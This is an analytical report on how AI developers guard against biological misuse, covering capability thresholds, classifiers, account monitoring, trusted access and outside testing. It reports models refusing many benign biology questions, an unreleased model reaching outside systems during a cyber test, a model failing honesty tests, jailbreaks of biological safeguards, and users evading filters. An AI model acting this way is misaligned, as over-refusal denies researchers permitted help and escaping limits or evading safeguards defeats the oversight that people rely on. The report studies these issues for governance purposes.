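OpenAI first rated a model High for biology in July 2025. The model was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code. OpenAI turned on the safeguards even though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The next month, it treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 the same way.

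Anthropic had already taken this approach in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. In a small planning trial, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 was over its threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the ASL-3 protections. Google DeepMind made a similar choice that August for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which had reached the alert threshold.

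These decisions seem right, mainly because proof takes so long. A company that waited for a laboratory trial like Active Site's before adding protections would be selling an unprotected model in the meantime. That trial's results suggest the companies may have acted earlier than they needed to. The protections also kept some legitimate researchers from getting answers, a real harm but a small one compared with a pandemic.

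OpenAI has since become more definite. In July 2026, it was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High, but in November it "determined" that the GPT-6.2 models meet the threshold. The label is now less informative than it used to be, however. GPT-6.2 Astra has the same level as ChatGPT agent, which is sixteen months older. The framework has no level between High and Critical, so the tests for Critical are increasingly important, and some of them are still experimental.

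OpenAI's response to hacking risks gives some idea of what would happen if a model were rated Critical in biology. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. On 3 September it released that model, GPT-6 Astra, with the Critical label and stronger protections. A Critical rating in biology might therefore not prevent a model's release. OpenAI would have to decide whether any safeguards were good enough for a model that could help an expert create a new pathogen. Its cyber decision is a poor guide to that judgment, because software companies can patch a flaw much faster than anyone can vaccinate a population.

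### What changed in late 2026

The frameworks focus on release, but several events in 2026 drew attention to what happens before it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during an internal cyber test. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It also said its safety rules were out of date and that it was rewriting them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out plans for more secure research systems and closer monitoring of models' reasoning.

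In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, as in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that engineers in those industries don't face.

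On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, use by staff, and release, with a required review between stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the controls during research. Models train without an internet connection, and training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

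For biology, the review before staff use is probably the most valuable of these changes. A model that knows a lot about pathogens becomes a risk as soon as an employee can misuse it or a thief can copy it, which may be months before release. However, OpenAI made the changes mainly in response to hacking and to models that escape their limits. The evaluation it required before internal use of GPT-6 Astra tested alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A model could pass that test and still give an employee dangerous help with a virus.

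On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

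Anthropic's pause on release depends on how good the protections are, whereas a capability threshold depends on what the model can do. Focusing on protections makes sense for biology, because leading models are already at or near the thresholds and filters are now what keeps dangerous answers from most users. Holding back a product also costs money, which is some evidence that Anthropic is serious. But Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters are good enough, and it can change its mind about the pause at any time.

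### Is a company a good judge of its own model?

Developers have advantages in judging whether their models are safe. They can test a model during training, with the safeguards on or off, and see how customers use it after release. Any outside reviewer would depend on the developer for much of its information. Developers can also act quickly. OpenAI fixed the refusal problem in GPT-6.2 less than three weeks after SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings, and few public agencies could have ordered a fix in that time.

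Developers find it harder to catch their own mistakes. On 22 September 2026, nearly three weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI corrected some scores in the system card because it had set up a health benchmark wrongly. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the correction, and the benchmark had nothing to do with pathogens. But a similar error in a biology test could lead a company to release a model with too little protection, and a correction three weeks later wouldn't undo the release.

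A more basic weakness is that the companies can rewrite the rules. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some revision is healthy, because the evidence changes, and Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for many updates. But the timing can look bad, as when the version of 14 May 2025 narrowed the kinds of insider theft that ASL-3 security had to withstand, eight days before Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model.

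The February 2026 rewrite was a bigger change. Anthropic (2026) presented it as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The rewrite added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if adequate protections weren't ready.

OpenAI's rules have become more flexible too. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the company's first framework, from December 2023, which limited deployment and development by level of risk. OpenAI could not release a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The 2025 version does not grade the remaining risk, and the leadership has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. This may well produce better decisions in unusual cases, but it makes it harder for outsiders to say that the company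 has broken its own rule. OpenAI also wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* itself, although that document exists to meet Californian and European rules.

Competition makes these decisions harder because a less careful developer can influence the safeguards at a more careful one. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and conclude that the change didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

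*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, who argue that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. They want developers to agree on thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one, but they don't specify exactly where the thresholds would be. OpenAI has also called for mandatory national safety requirements and supports a California bill on AI-enabled biological threats. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that might burden smaller rivals, so their support isn't purely public-spirited. OpenAI's argument about competition is still a good one, and it applies especially to a company considering whether to delay a profitable model because of an unproven biological risk.

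## Who checks the answers a released model gives about pathogens?

After release, a developer relies mainly on its own software to check the model's answers about pathogens. Employees look at a small share of accounts, usually after something has looked wrong. People outside the company normally learn about a case only if the company discloses it.

### The path of one question

Suppose a graduate student asks Claude Fable 5 why some strains of bird flu infect mammals more easily than others. The student is writing a thesis on disease surveillance but doesn't say so. Anthropic has published a fairly detailed account of its checks, so we can follow the question through them.

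The first check is the model's own training. Developers show a model examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining them, and the model extends the pattern to requests it has never seen. The developers choose the examples and the principles behind them. The learned behavior is hard to inspect because the model doesn't contain a readable list of forbidden topics. The model would probably answer a student's question that textbooks discuss.

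Classifiers are the next check. When one fires, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic counts virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, so there is a good chance the weaker model would answer the student.

Anthropic calls the classifier's rules a constitution. Staff write the rules, ask experts inside and outside the company to comment on them, create training data that follows them, and retrain the classifier. The outside experts can object to a rule, but Anthropic decides. The classifier also has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

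Anthropic also monitors accounts over time, because it can learn little about a person from a single question. Its risk report lists "offline monitoring" alongside the real-time classifiers. Checks after a conversation can find a pattern that no single message showed. The main rules at this stage are Anthropic's Usage Policy, which covers what customers may do, and its Supported Regions Policy, which covers where they may be located.

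Once an account stands out, human investigators review its activity, try to work out who is behind it, and ban the accounts involved. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, their leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. They would review the student's account only if something else about it looked odd, such as a hidden location.

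The last step is to tell someone outside the company. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Anthropic decides when sharing is appropriate, and that decision matters because a ban covers only its own services. Another company that hasn't been warned may accept the same customer.

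### Why people cannot approve each answer

It would be impractical for a qualified person to approve every answer about biology before the user sees it. Suppose, for illustration, that users ask 1,000,000 biology questions, that 10 of these are malicious, and that an expert needs five minutes to judge each answer. Experts would spend about 83,000 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for 40 people, looking for those 10 questions, and every user would have to wait.

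A classifier reduces the number of exchanges that need review. Suppose, again only for illustration, that it catches 99% of malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| Illustrative figures | Questions asked | Questions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | about 10 |
| Legitimate | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

About 0.1% of the flagged questions are real cases (9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 9,999.9)). A reviewer would have to read about 1,000 of them to find one, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

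Reducing false alarms would help the reviewer far more than catching a larger share of the malicious questions, since the classifier already finds nearly all of those. Anthropic reports that after an update in August 2026, Fable 5 passed about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. If false alarms in the example fell by the same share, 1,500 would remain, and about one flag in 150 would be real.

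Looking at accounts instead of single questions also helps. An ordinary user who asks ten questions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 0.4% chance of setting off two or more alarms. Someone who asks ten malicious questions will almost certainly set off at least two. But false alarms aren't independent. A virologist asks about viruses all day, so the accounts with the most flags will include many people whose job is to study disease.

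This is why classifiers block answers without human review, while investigators focus on a few accounts. False alarms therefore burden users more than reviewers. In the example, 10,000 legitimate questions get a weaker answer, or none, so that the company can stop 10 malicious ones. The example also favours the classifier, because it assumes that software can recognise malice and not only topics.

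### What the filters block and what they miss

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured both kinds of error in 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts in three tiers:

- *Catastrophe Avoidance* (249 prompts) covers a very narrow set of topics, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these prompts from general users, and developers should keep the material out of training data.
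- *Biomedical DURC* (149 prompts), short for dual-use research of concern, covers subjects such as general methods for engineering viruses. Verified researchers should get answers, but the general public should not.
- *Related Biology* (144 prompts) covers harmless subjects, as well as basic or widely known facts about risky ones. Models should always answer.

The team gave each prompt to every model ten times. If the developer's system didn't block the request, three other AI models judged whether the answer contained the requested information. An answer with a warning counted as an answer, while a vague reply on a related topic counted as a refusal. The judges didn't assess whether answers were correct, so the scores measure which information a model will give, but not how much that information would help anyone.

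Marshall and most of the team work at SecureBio, which now repeats the test regularly. The table combines some of the original scores with newer ones from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). The "hazardous" column covers the first two tiers together.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | about 98–100% |
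| GPT-5.5 (May 2026) | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.7 (early November 2026) | about 80% | about 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (29 October 2026) | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (5 November 2026) | about 99% | 56.7% |

In late October, Opus 5.5 refused the equivalent of about 90 of the 144 benign prompts, which a model should always answer. The set is deliberately difficult. Ten of its 24 themes, including virology and biosafety, are close to the boundary with dangerous material, and the two original models that over-refused most, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, did so mainly on those themes. A question about photosynthesis would be much less likely to be refused. Over-blocking therefore mostly affects people who study pathogens professionally, including those who work on vaccines and laboratory safety.

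Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models are more likely than other companies' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. Refusing conceptual questions is the hardest part of this strictness to defend, because understanding an idea falls far short of being able to use it in a laboratory.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because it would otherwise have had to delay the release for weeks or months. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers objected as soon as they learned the system would reroute their questions. The August update let through many more questions about health and coursework, but Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

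A finer line is hard to draw because medicine often starts with something harmful. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A researcher's early questions on such a project would look much like those of someone interested in poisons.

xAI's Grok 4.7 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 strike very different balances between refusing hazardous prompts and answering benign ones. In early November, Grok answered about 80 of the 398 hazardous prompts and refused only a few benign ones. Opus answered about four hazardous prompts but refused about 62 benign ones. Which is better depends on how much worse it is to help one dangerous person than to hinder a researcher, and that question has no technical answer. The possibility of a pandemic makes the stricter choice easier to justify for the top tier than for the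 other two. At present, xAI and Anthropic each make this choice for the public.

Strict filters at one company also provide less protection if people can use other models. DeepSeek-V3.1, which has open weights, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts by itself, and a user with six models could get answers to 388. The four leading closed models that the team retested in July together answered only about 60%, and Claude Opus 4.8 added nothing to that total. Older open models will often give worse answers, which is some protection, but open models are steadily improving.

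In the same test, one theme in the top tier accounted for 42–45% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered, and most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues have not publicly named the theme. A company that overlooks a subject when it writes its rules may well overlook it in its own tests too, which is a good reason to have someone else write some of the questions.

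### Safeguards that move after release

Opus 5.5's score on benign prompts rose by almost 20 percentage points in a week, while its refusal of hazardous ones barely changed. This is good evidence that some of the earlier blocking was unnecessary. SecureBio saw a less welcome change in Grok 4.7, whose refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. Its score on benign prompts was already high and rose only slightly.

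Marshall and colleagues had noticed such changes earlier in the year, when they retested four models within weeks. The share of hazardous prompts refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20, and stayed the same for Claude Opus 4.8.

The test can also indicate whether a developer changed the model or the filter around it. When a filter blocks a request, the developer's programming interface returns a special signal, but when the model declines, it writes a reply. All of Gemini's refusals in May were written replies, but by July almost all were blocks. This suggests that Google had added a filter or tightened an existing one, and it may not have changed the model.

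Developers have good reasons to adjust filters, and Anthropic announced its August change publicly. But a system card describes the safeguards at or just before launch, and the decision to release a model depends partly on how well those safeguards work. If an outside body approved a model only at release, the company could loosen the approved filters a month later. Any approval would have to cover later changes too, or at least come with regular retesting.

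### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The scientists had all got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic said it was not claiming that they intended harm, and it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with many technical details.

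In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and was designed to send a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days, and Claude later helped edit papers from the same line of research, which described the work in less alarming terms.

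This is an automated form of the "model shopping" that Marshall and colleagues warn about. Anthropic's classifier worked as intended, but the researchers could still have got an answer from another company's model.

The second case involved a researcher at a credible institution who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers block such work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. In the BioTIER tests, these refused only 28.1% and 41.1% of hazardous prompts, whereas Anthropic's most capable models refused more than 90%. Anthropic believes the help was limited and mostly clerical. Putting the strongest filters on the strongest models seems a reasonable policy, and here it worked roughly as intended, but it depends on the company correctly judging which of its models are too weak to be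 dangerous.

The classifiers did much less in the other three cases. In one, Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen that gene's effect. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

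The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher was looking for painkillers and other medicines in animal venoms. Another was redesigning toxins under a national research programme, and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. The biological classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic designed it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

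Fox Business' headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, suggests more success than Anthropic had. Anthropic banned the accounts, but in three of the five cases Claude had already provided a good deal of help.

Most of the warning signs in the five cases came from context: the military institute, the disguised location and the deliberately vague reports. Each could have an innocent explanation. A scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude has to hide their location to use it, even for cancer research. Anthropic cited its rule about regions when it banned the accounts in the two toxin cases. A geographical rule is easier to apply than a judgement about motives, but it is crude. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian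 science.

Outsiders can't check any of this, since Anthropic chose the cases and removed the identifying details. The company also benefits from looking vigilant, and the cases support its argument for selling its best biological capabilities only to customers it has vetted. But it had little to gain by revealing that its classifiers let so much through, which makes the account more believable.

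### Access for biologists whom a company has checked

Anthropic concluded from these cases that a classifier can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harm when beneficial and harmful requests look the same. It now argues that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. BioTIER's middle tier reflects a similar view, since it contains questions that a model should answer for a verified researcher and refuse for everyone else.

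OpenAI has two levels of access. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the first, which lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for legitimate biological work after they supply information about themselves and what they plan to do. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes the second, a less restricted version of OpenAI's services for selected institutions. The company considers an institution's governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls, before it grants access. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

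The higher level is GPT-Rosalind, a series of models built for the life sciences. It began as a restricted preview in April 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says it has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since 11 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an organisation with a business or enterprise agreement must still apply for access, and only approved users can then use the model. Laboratories at American universities can apply through a separate academic plan. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use for defensive work, such as disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and developing medical countermeasures.

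Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Mythos models are among the company's most capable, and the general public can't use them. Anthropic's AI for Science programme gives free credits to academic and non-profit scientists, but they get the standard models and no exemption from the Usage Policy.

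Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that, from 8 July 2026, Anthropic may also ask people with consumer accounts for government identification and biometric data. This would make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name. But proof of identity doesn't show whether someone has a good reason to ask about a pathogen such as bird flu.

Checking organisations is practical because an institution with a biosafety officer and a reputation to lose can supervise its own staff. But a malicious employee gets the same access as everyone else on the approved list, and a capable scientist without a suitable employer may get none. The graduate student with the bird flu question could apply through an American university laboratory, while a student in Brazil or Kenya would need an organisation with the right kind of contract, even though an outbreak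 could easily start in either country.

Anthropic's five cases would be difficult for these programmes too. The users were working scientists, and most could describe a plausible medical purpose, so checking only their qualifications might have let several in. Checking their institutions and any military links would have worked better, at least in the first case. But the poxvirus account shows that the person using an account may not be the one who opened it.

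For this reason, Anthropic wants to keep some record of what users do, even in programmes for people it has already checked. The platform in the first case had hidden its content by using a service that retained no data. Legitimate customers also like such services, because a drug developer may not want a supplier to keep copies of its research. Customers that want the most capable biological models may have to give up some of that secrecy.

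## What do outside testers do before release, and can they stop one?

Before releasing a model, a developer may let people outside the company test it. These testers look for dangerous abilities, try out the safeguards and tell the company what they found. They can't stop the release. Their influence depends on whether the company listens and whether they are free to publish.

Companies treat outside tests as useful but optional. According to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, use outsiders "where appropriate" to confirm a safety claim or supply missing expertise. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

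### SecureBio's review of GPT-6.2 Astra

The best-documented recent example in biology is the review of GPT-6.2 Astra by SecureBio, the non-profit that created the BioTIER refusal test. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026 and received preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November, OpenAI supplied updated versions that were candidates for launch. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model publicly four days later, on 17 November.

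SecureBio tested several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. A "railfree" version, which OpenAI has not released, had no biological safeguards, so it showed what someone could do with the model after defeating every protection. Another version could refuse requests but had no classifiers. SecureBio also tested three configurations with the full protections that ordinary users would encounter.

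One of the tests asked the model to help get dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' screening. The share of requests refused depended almost entirely on the version:

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Protections switched on | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Railfree | None | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | The model's own refusals | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | The model's own refusals | 100% |
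| Three production configurations | Refusals and classifiers | 100% |

The 2.1% was the most important finding because earlier OpenAI models, tested in the same way, had refused every request. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. That is better than helping directly, but SecureBio warned that the user might be able to apply the same advice to something harmful.

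An ordinary user would not have noticed the problem, because the classifiers blocked every request throughout the review. The model's own refusals still matter because somebody may find a way around the classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for vetted researchers. If someone malicious then gains access to a vetted account, the model's training may be the only remaining safeguard against a dangerous request.

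OpenAI sent the updated version a week after it received the preliminary findings. This is a good result for an outside review, since the company's own checks had either missed the weakness or not yet led to a fix. But the 100% score is slightly less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed, and a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without handling related ones more safely.

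SecureBio also measured what the model could do. With the classifiers off, the first version scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for human experts and about 58% for the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra. It scored about the same on a newer edition of the test that is harder to pass with shortcuts. On other tests, the model improved a little on questions about human pathogens but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. These scores leave out questions the model refused, so they measure its knowledge rather than the help a member of the public would get.

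Other tests used longer tasks. In one, the model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and the railfree version matched or beat the published performance in some cases. On the DNA-screening task, the railfree version scored 69.8%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model themselves, which can reveal problems that a fixed list of questions misses.

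OpenAI had SecureBio's findings in time to act on them. But SecureBio published its summary and full technical report on 2 December, 15 days after the release, which was too late for anyone else to use them to argue for a delay.

### What makes an outside review credible

SecureBio has published the rules it follows when it tests a company's model. Many come from AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent assessments. SecureBio belongs to the forum, a group of testing organisations, and helped write the standard, so its compliance is partly self-assessed. It does publish the details, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a check against AEF-1.

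Testers first need adequate access to the model. A low score on the public version may mean only that the model refused to answer, and testing only a version without safeguards may exaggerate the danger to the public. SecureBio therefore asks for models as close as possible to the ones that will go on sale, and for versions without safety training or filters. It discloses which versions it received, and must say in its public report if it thinks the access was inadequate.

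SecureBio's reviews of OpenAI models show how much access can vary. From 2 to 9 April 2026, it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5, both with the biological content filters off. It found that the model did very well on biology questions, but it couldn't learn how well the filters worked. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had versions with the filters on and versions with them off, and 18 days between first access and its final report.

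Testers also need enough time to test the fix after they report a fault. If SecureBio had received GPT-6.2 Astra for only a week, it could have reported the weak refusals but might not have seen the updated version. Even eighteen days is too short for a new study of what people can do at a laboratory bench, since Active Site's hands-on trial lasted eight weeks.

A tester also needs questions that the developer hasn't seen. Otherwise the developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would mean very little. SecureBio keeps a set of tasks, called a holdout set, that it shares with nobody. If a model did much better on the shared tasks than on the holdout set, SecureBio would suspect that the model had been trained on the shared ones. It also places distinctive strings of text in its tests so it can search for leaked copies. Companies get overall scores but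 not the answers to private tests, and they may not train on any of the material.

SecureBio chooses its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio also writes its own conclusions and publishes them separately from OpenAI's report when it judges that appropriate. OpenAI sees the text first and can ask for the removal of confidential business information, but it can't remove a result for being embarrassing. SecureBio withholds details that could help someone cause harm, and says whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

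SecureBio can correct a company that describes its findings selectively, but not all outside testers have this independence. The two pandemic scientists whom OpenAI invited to question GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an internal report, so readers have to trust that OpenAI quoted a representative verdict from it.

Financial independence is the hardest condition to satisfy. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses this arrangement in its public reports and refuses any payment that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, but a tester that needs to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the present funding "brittle and unsustainable", because many assessors are small organisations that can easily become dependent on the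 companies they assess.

Income from public contracts makes it easier for outside testers to risk offending a developer, but they still need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats, as part of a consortium led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. SecureBio already had a contract with CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

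### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work. Its biologists and chemists measure how well models answer expert questions and plan laboratory work. Other staff attack the safeguards meant to keep that ability from people who would misuse it.

In 2025, AISI spent several months testing the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unusually deep access, including versions with some protections removed and details of the rules the safeguards enforced. AISI reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by further training its monitoring systems. Anthropic has also given AISI access to its classifiers, and redesigned part of its system after government testers found a serious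 flaw that let them bypass it.

AISI's findings from that year suggest that such attention is worthwhile. Its experts tested two models released six months apart, looking for a jailbreak that worked across many biological questions. They needed about ten minutes to find one for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The safeguards had improved a lot, but an expert could still have got past them in a day.

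AISI gets this access through voluntary agreements. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one that July. In these memoranda, the two sides agree to share information about risks, but the companies don't have to wait for AISI's opinion before releasing a model. No British law gives AISI the power to demand access to a model or block its release.

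Much of AISI's recent published work on OpenAI's models concerns risks other than pathogens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers attacks on a simulated company network with the models' cyber safeguards off. Like SecureBio's report, this study came out after the models were released. AISI published it on 1 December, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and almost three months after it released GPT-6 Astra.

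AISI also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network was formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and has since refocused on the science of measurement. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, published in July 2026, calls independent evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI. Shared methods would help all the members, but the document doesn't give them the power to test a model if its developer refuses.

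### Why nobody can yet compare the results

Suppose one company reports that its safeguards stop 95% of dangerous biology requests, and another reports 90%. The first may be safer, or it may have tested with easier questions, or asked them directly while the second company disguised them. Its filter may also be so strict that it blocks questions from medical students. Readers can't tell which is true from the percentages alone.

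GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, addressed this problem in June 2026 in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. Developers rely more and more on safeguards to justify releasing capable models, but there is no agreed way to tell whether those safeguards work, how they compare, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. The proposal makes seven recommendations under four principles:

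- Companies should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often they block harmless prompts. They should also report in a standard way how easily people can get round the safeguards, and how the model performs when someone does.
- They should assess each main way of offering a model separately, because the public, business customers and vetted researchers may all get different protections.
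- They should say in advance how safeguards will strengthen as a model gives more uplift, even within one capability level, and how they will reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge.
- They should create trusted access for vetted scientists as models become more useful for research, and add other oversight wherever they relax the model's restrictions.

SecureBio's review is a good argument for the second of these. In one test, the same underlying model refused 0%, 2.1% or 100% of requests depending on the version, so a single score for "GPT-6.2 Astra" would have hidden the most useful information. The third principle addresses a problem at OpenAI, which gives every model between High and Critical the same biological rating. Under GovAI's approach, a model near the top of that range would need stronger protections than one that had just entered it.

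GovAI acknowledges that its recommendations are incomplete. Current tests focus on the safeguards around the model and reveal much less about identity checks or the monitoring of accounts after release. GovAI's preliminary framework would also cover these and combine the results into "safeguard levels". The levels would indicate whether a product's protections are adequate against different kinds of attacker, since protections that stop a curious beginner might be far too weak against a well-funded group.

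A shared benchmark needs to stay secret to remain useful. If every developer has the questions, each can train its filters to recognise them, and the scores will improve more than the protection does. An independent organisation could keep some of the questions and run the tests, but it would need regular access to every major model, which companies don't currently have to give.

Companies differ even in how they describe their ability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up STREAM, a standard for what model reports should disclose about their tests, starting with chemistry and biology. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports available, yet each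 contained useful information that the others left out. A reader would have struggled to tell from them which model was most capable in biology.

Better reporting would take little effort, and companies could start with their next release. Agreeing on methods will take longer. NTI and Concordia AI have set up a working group on biological evaluations, with technical input from SecureBio, that will include organisations from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. Chinese participation is especially valuable because a standard that only Western companies follow would leave out many of the leading open models.

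### What a company can do with an unwelcome result

A company decides whether to invite a tester, which one, which models to hand over and when. SecureBio can choose its methods within those limits. It can say publicly if it thinks it has too little access, and it can decline to run an evaluation if the company offers too little protection against harmful use of its tests, but neither would prevent a launch.

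The company also decides what to do with the findings. OpenAI fixed the problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, but the fix was relatively easy, and leaving the problem in place would have been awkward to explain later. Nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if SecureBio had recommended a three-month delay. The final report arrived on a Friday and the launch was the following Tuesday, which left little time to argue about a new problem.

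Companies sometimes stop a release themselves after a bad test result. In September 2026, OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the decision was OpenAI's own, and it could have chosen to launch the model anyway.

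SecureBio has described the same weakness in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to its Mythos model, so they had time to find and repair vulnerable systems before wider deployment. SecureBio considers this a success, but an "ad hoc" one, because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. A similar head start would help in biology, but a hospital or health ministry would need far longer than a software company to prepare.

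Outside testers can put pressure on a developer mainly through publicity, which works best on companies that care about their reputation. It is much less effective when a developer never invites testers. Proposals to make outside review binding are partly meant to solve that problem.

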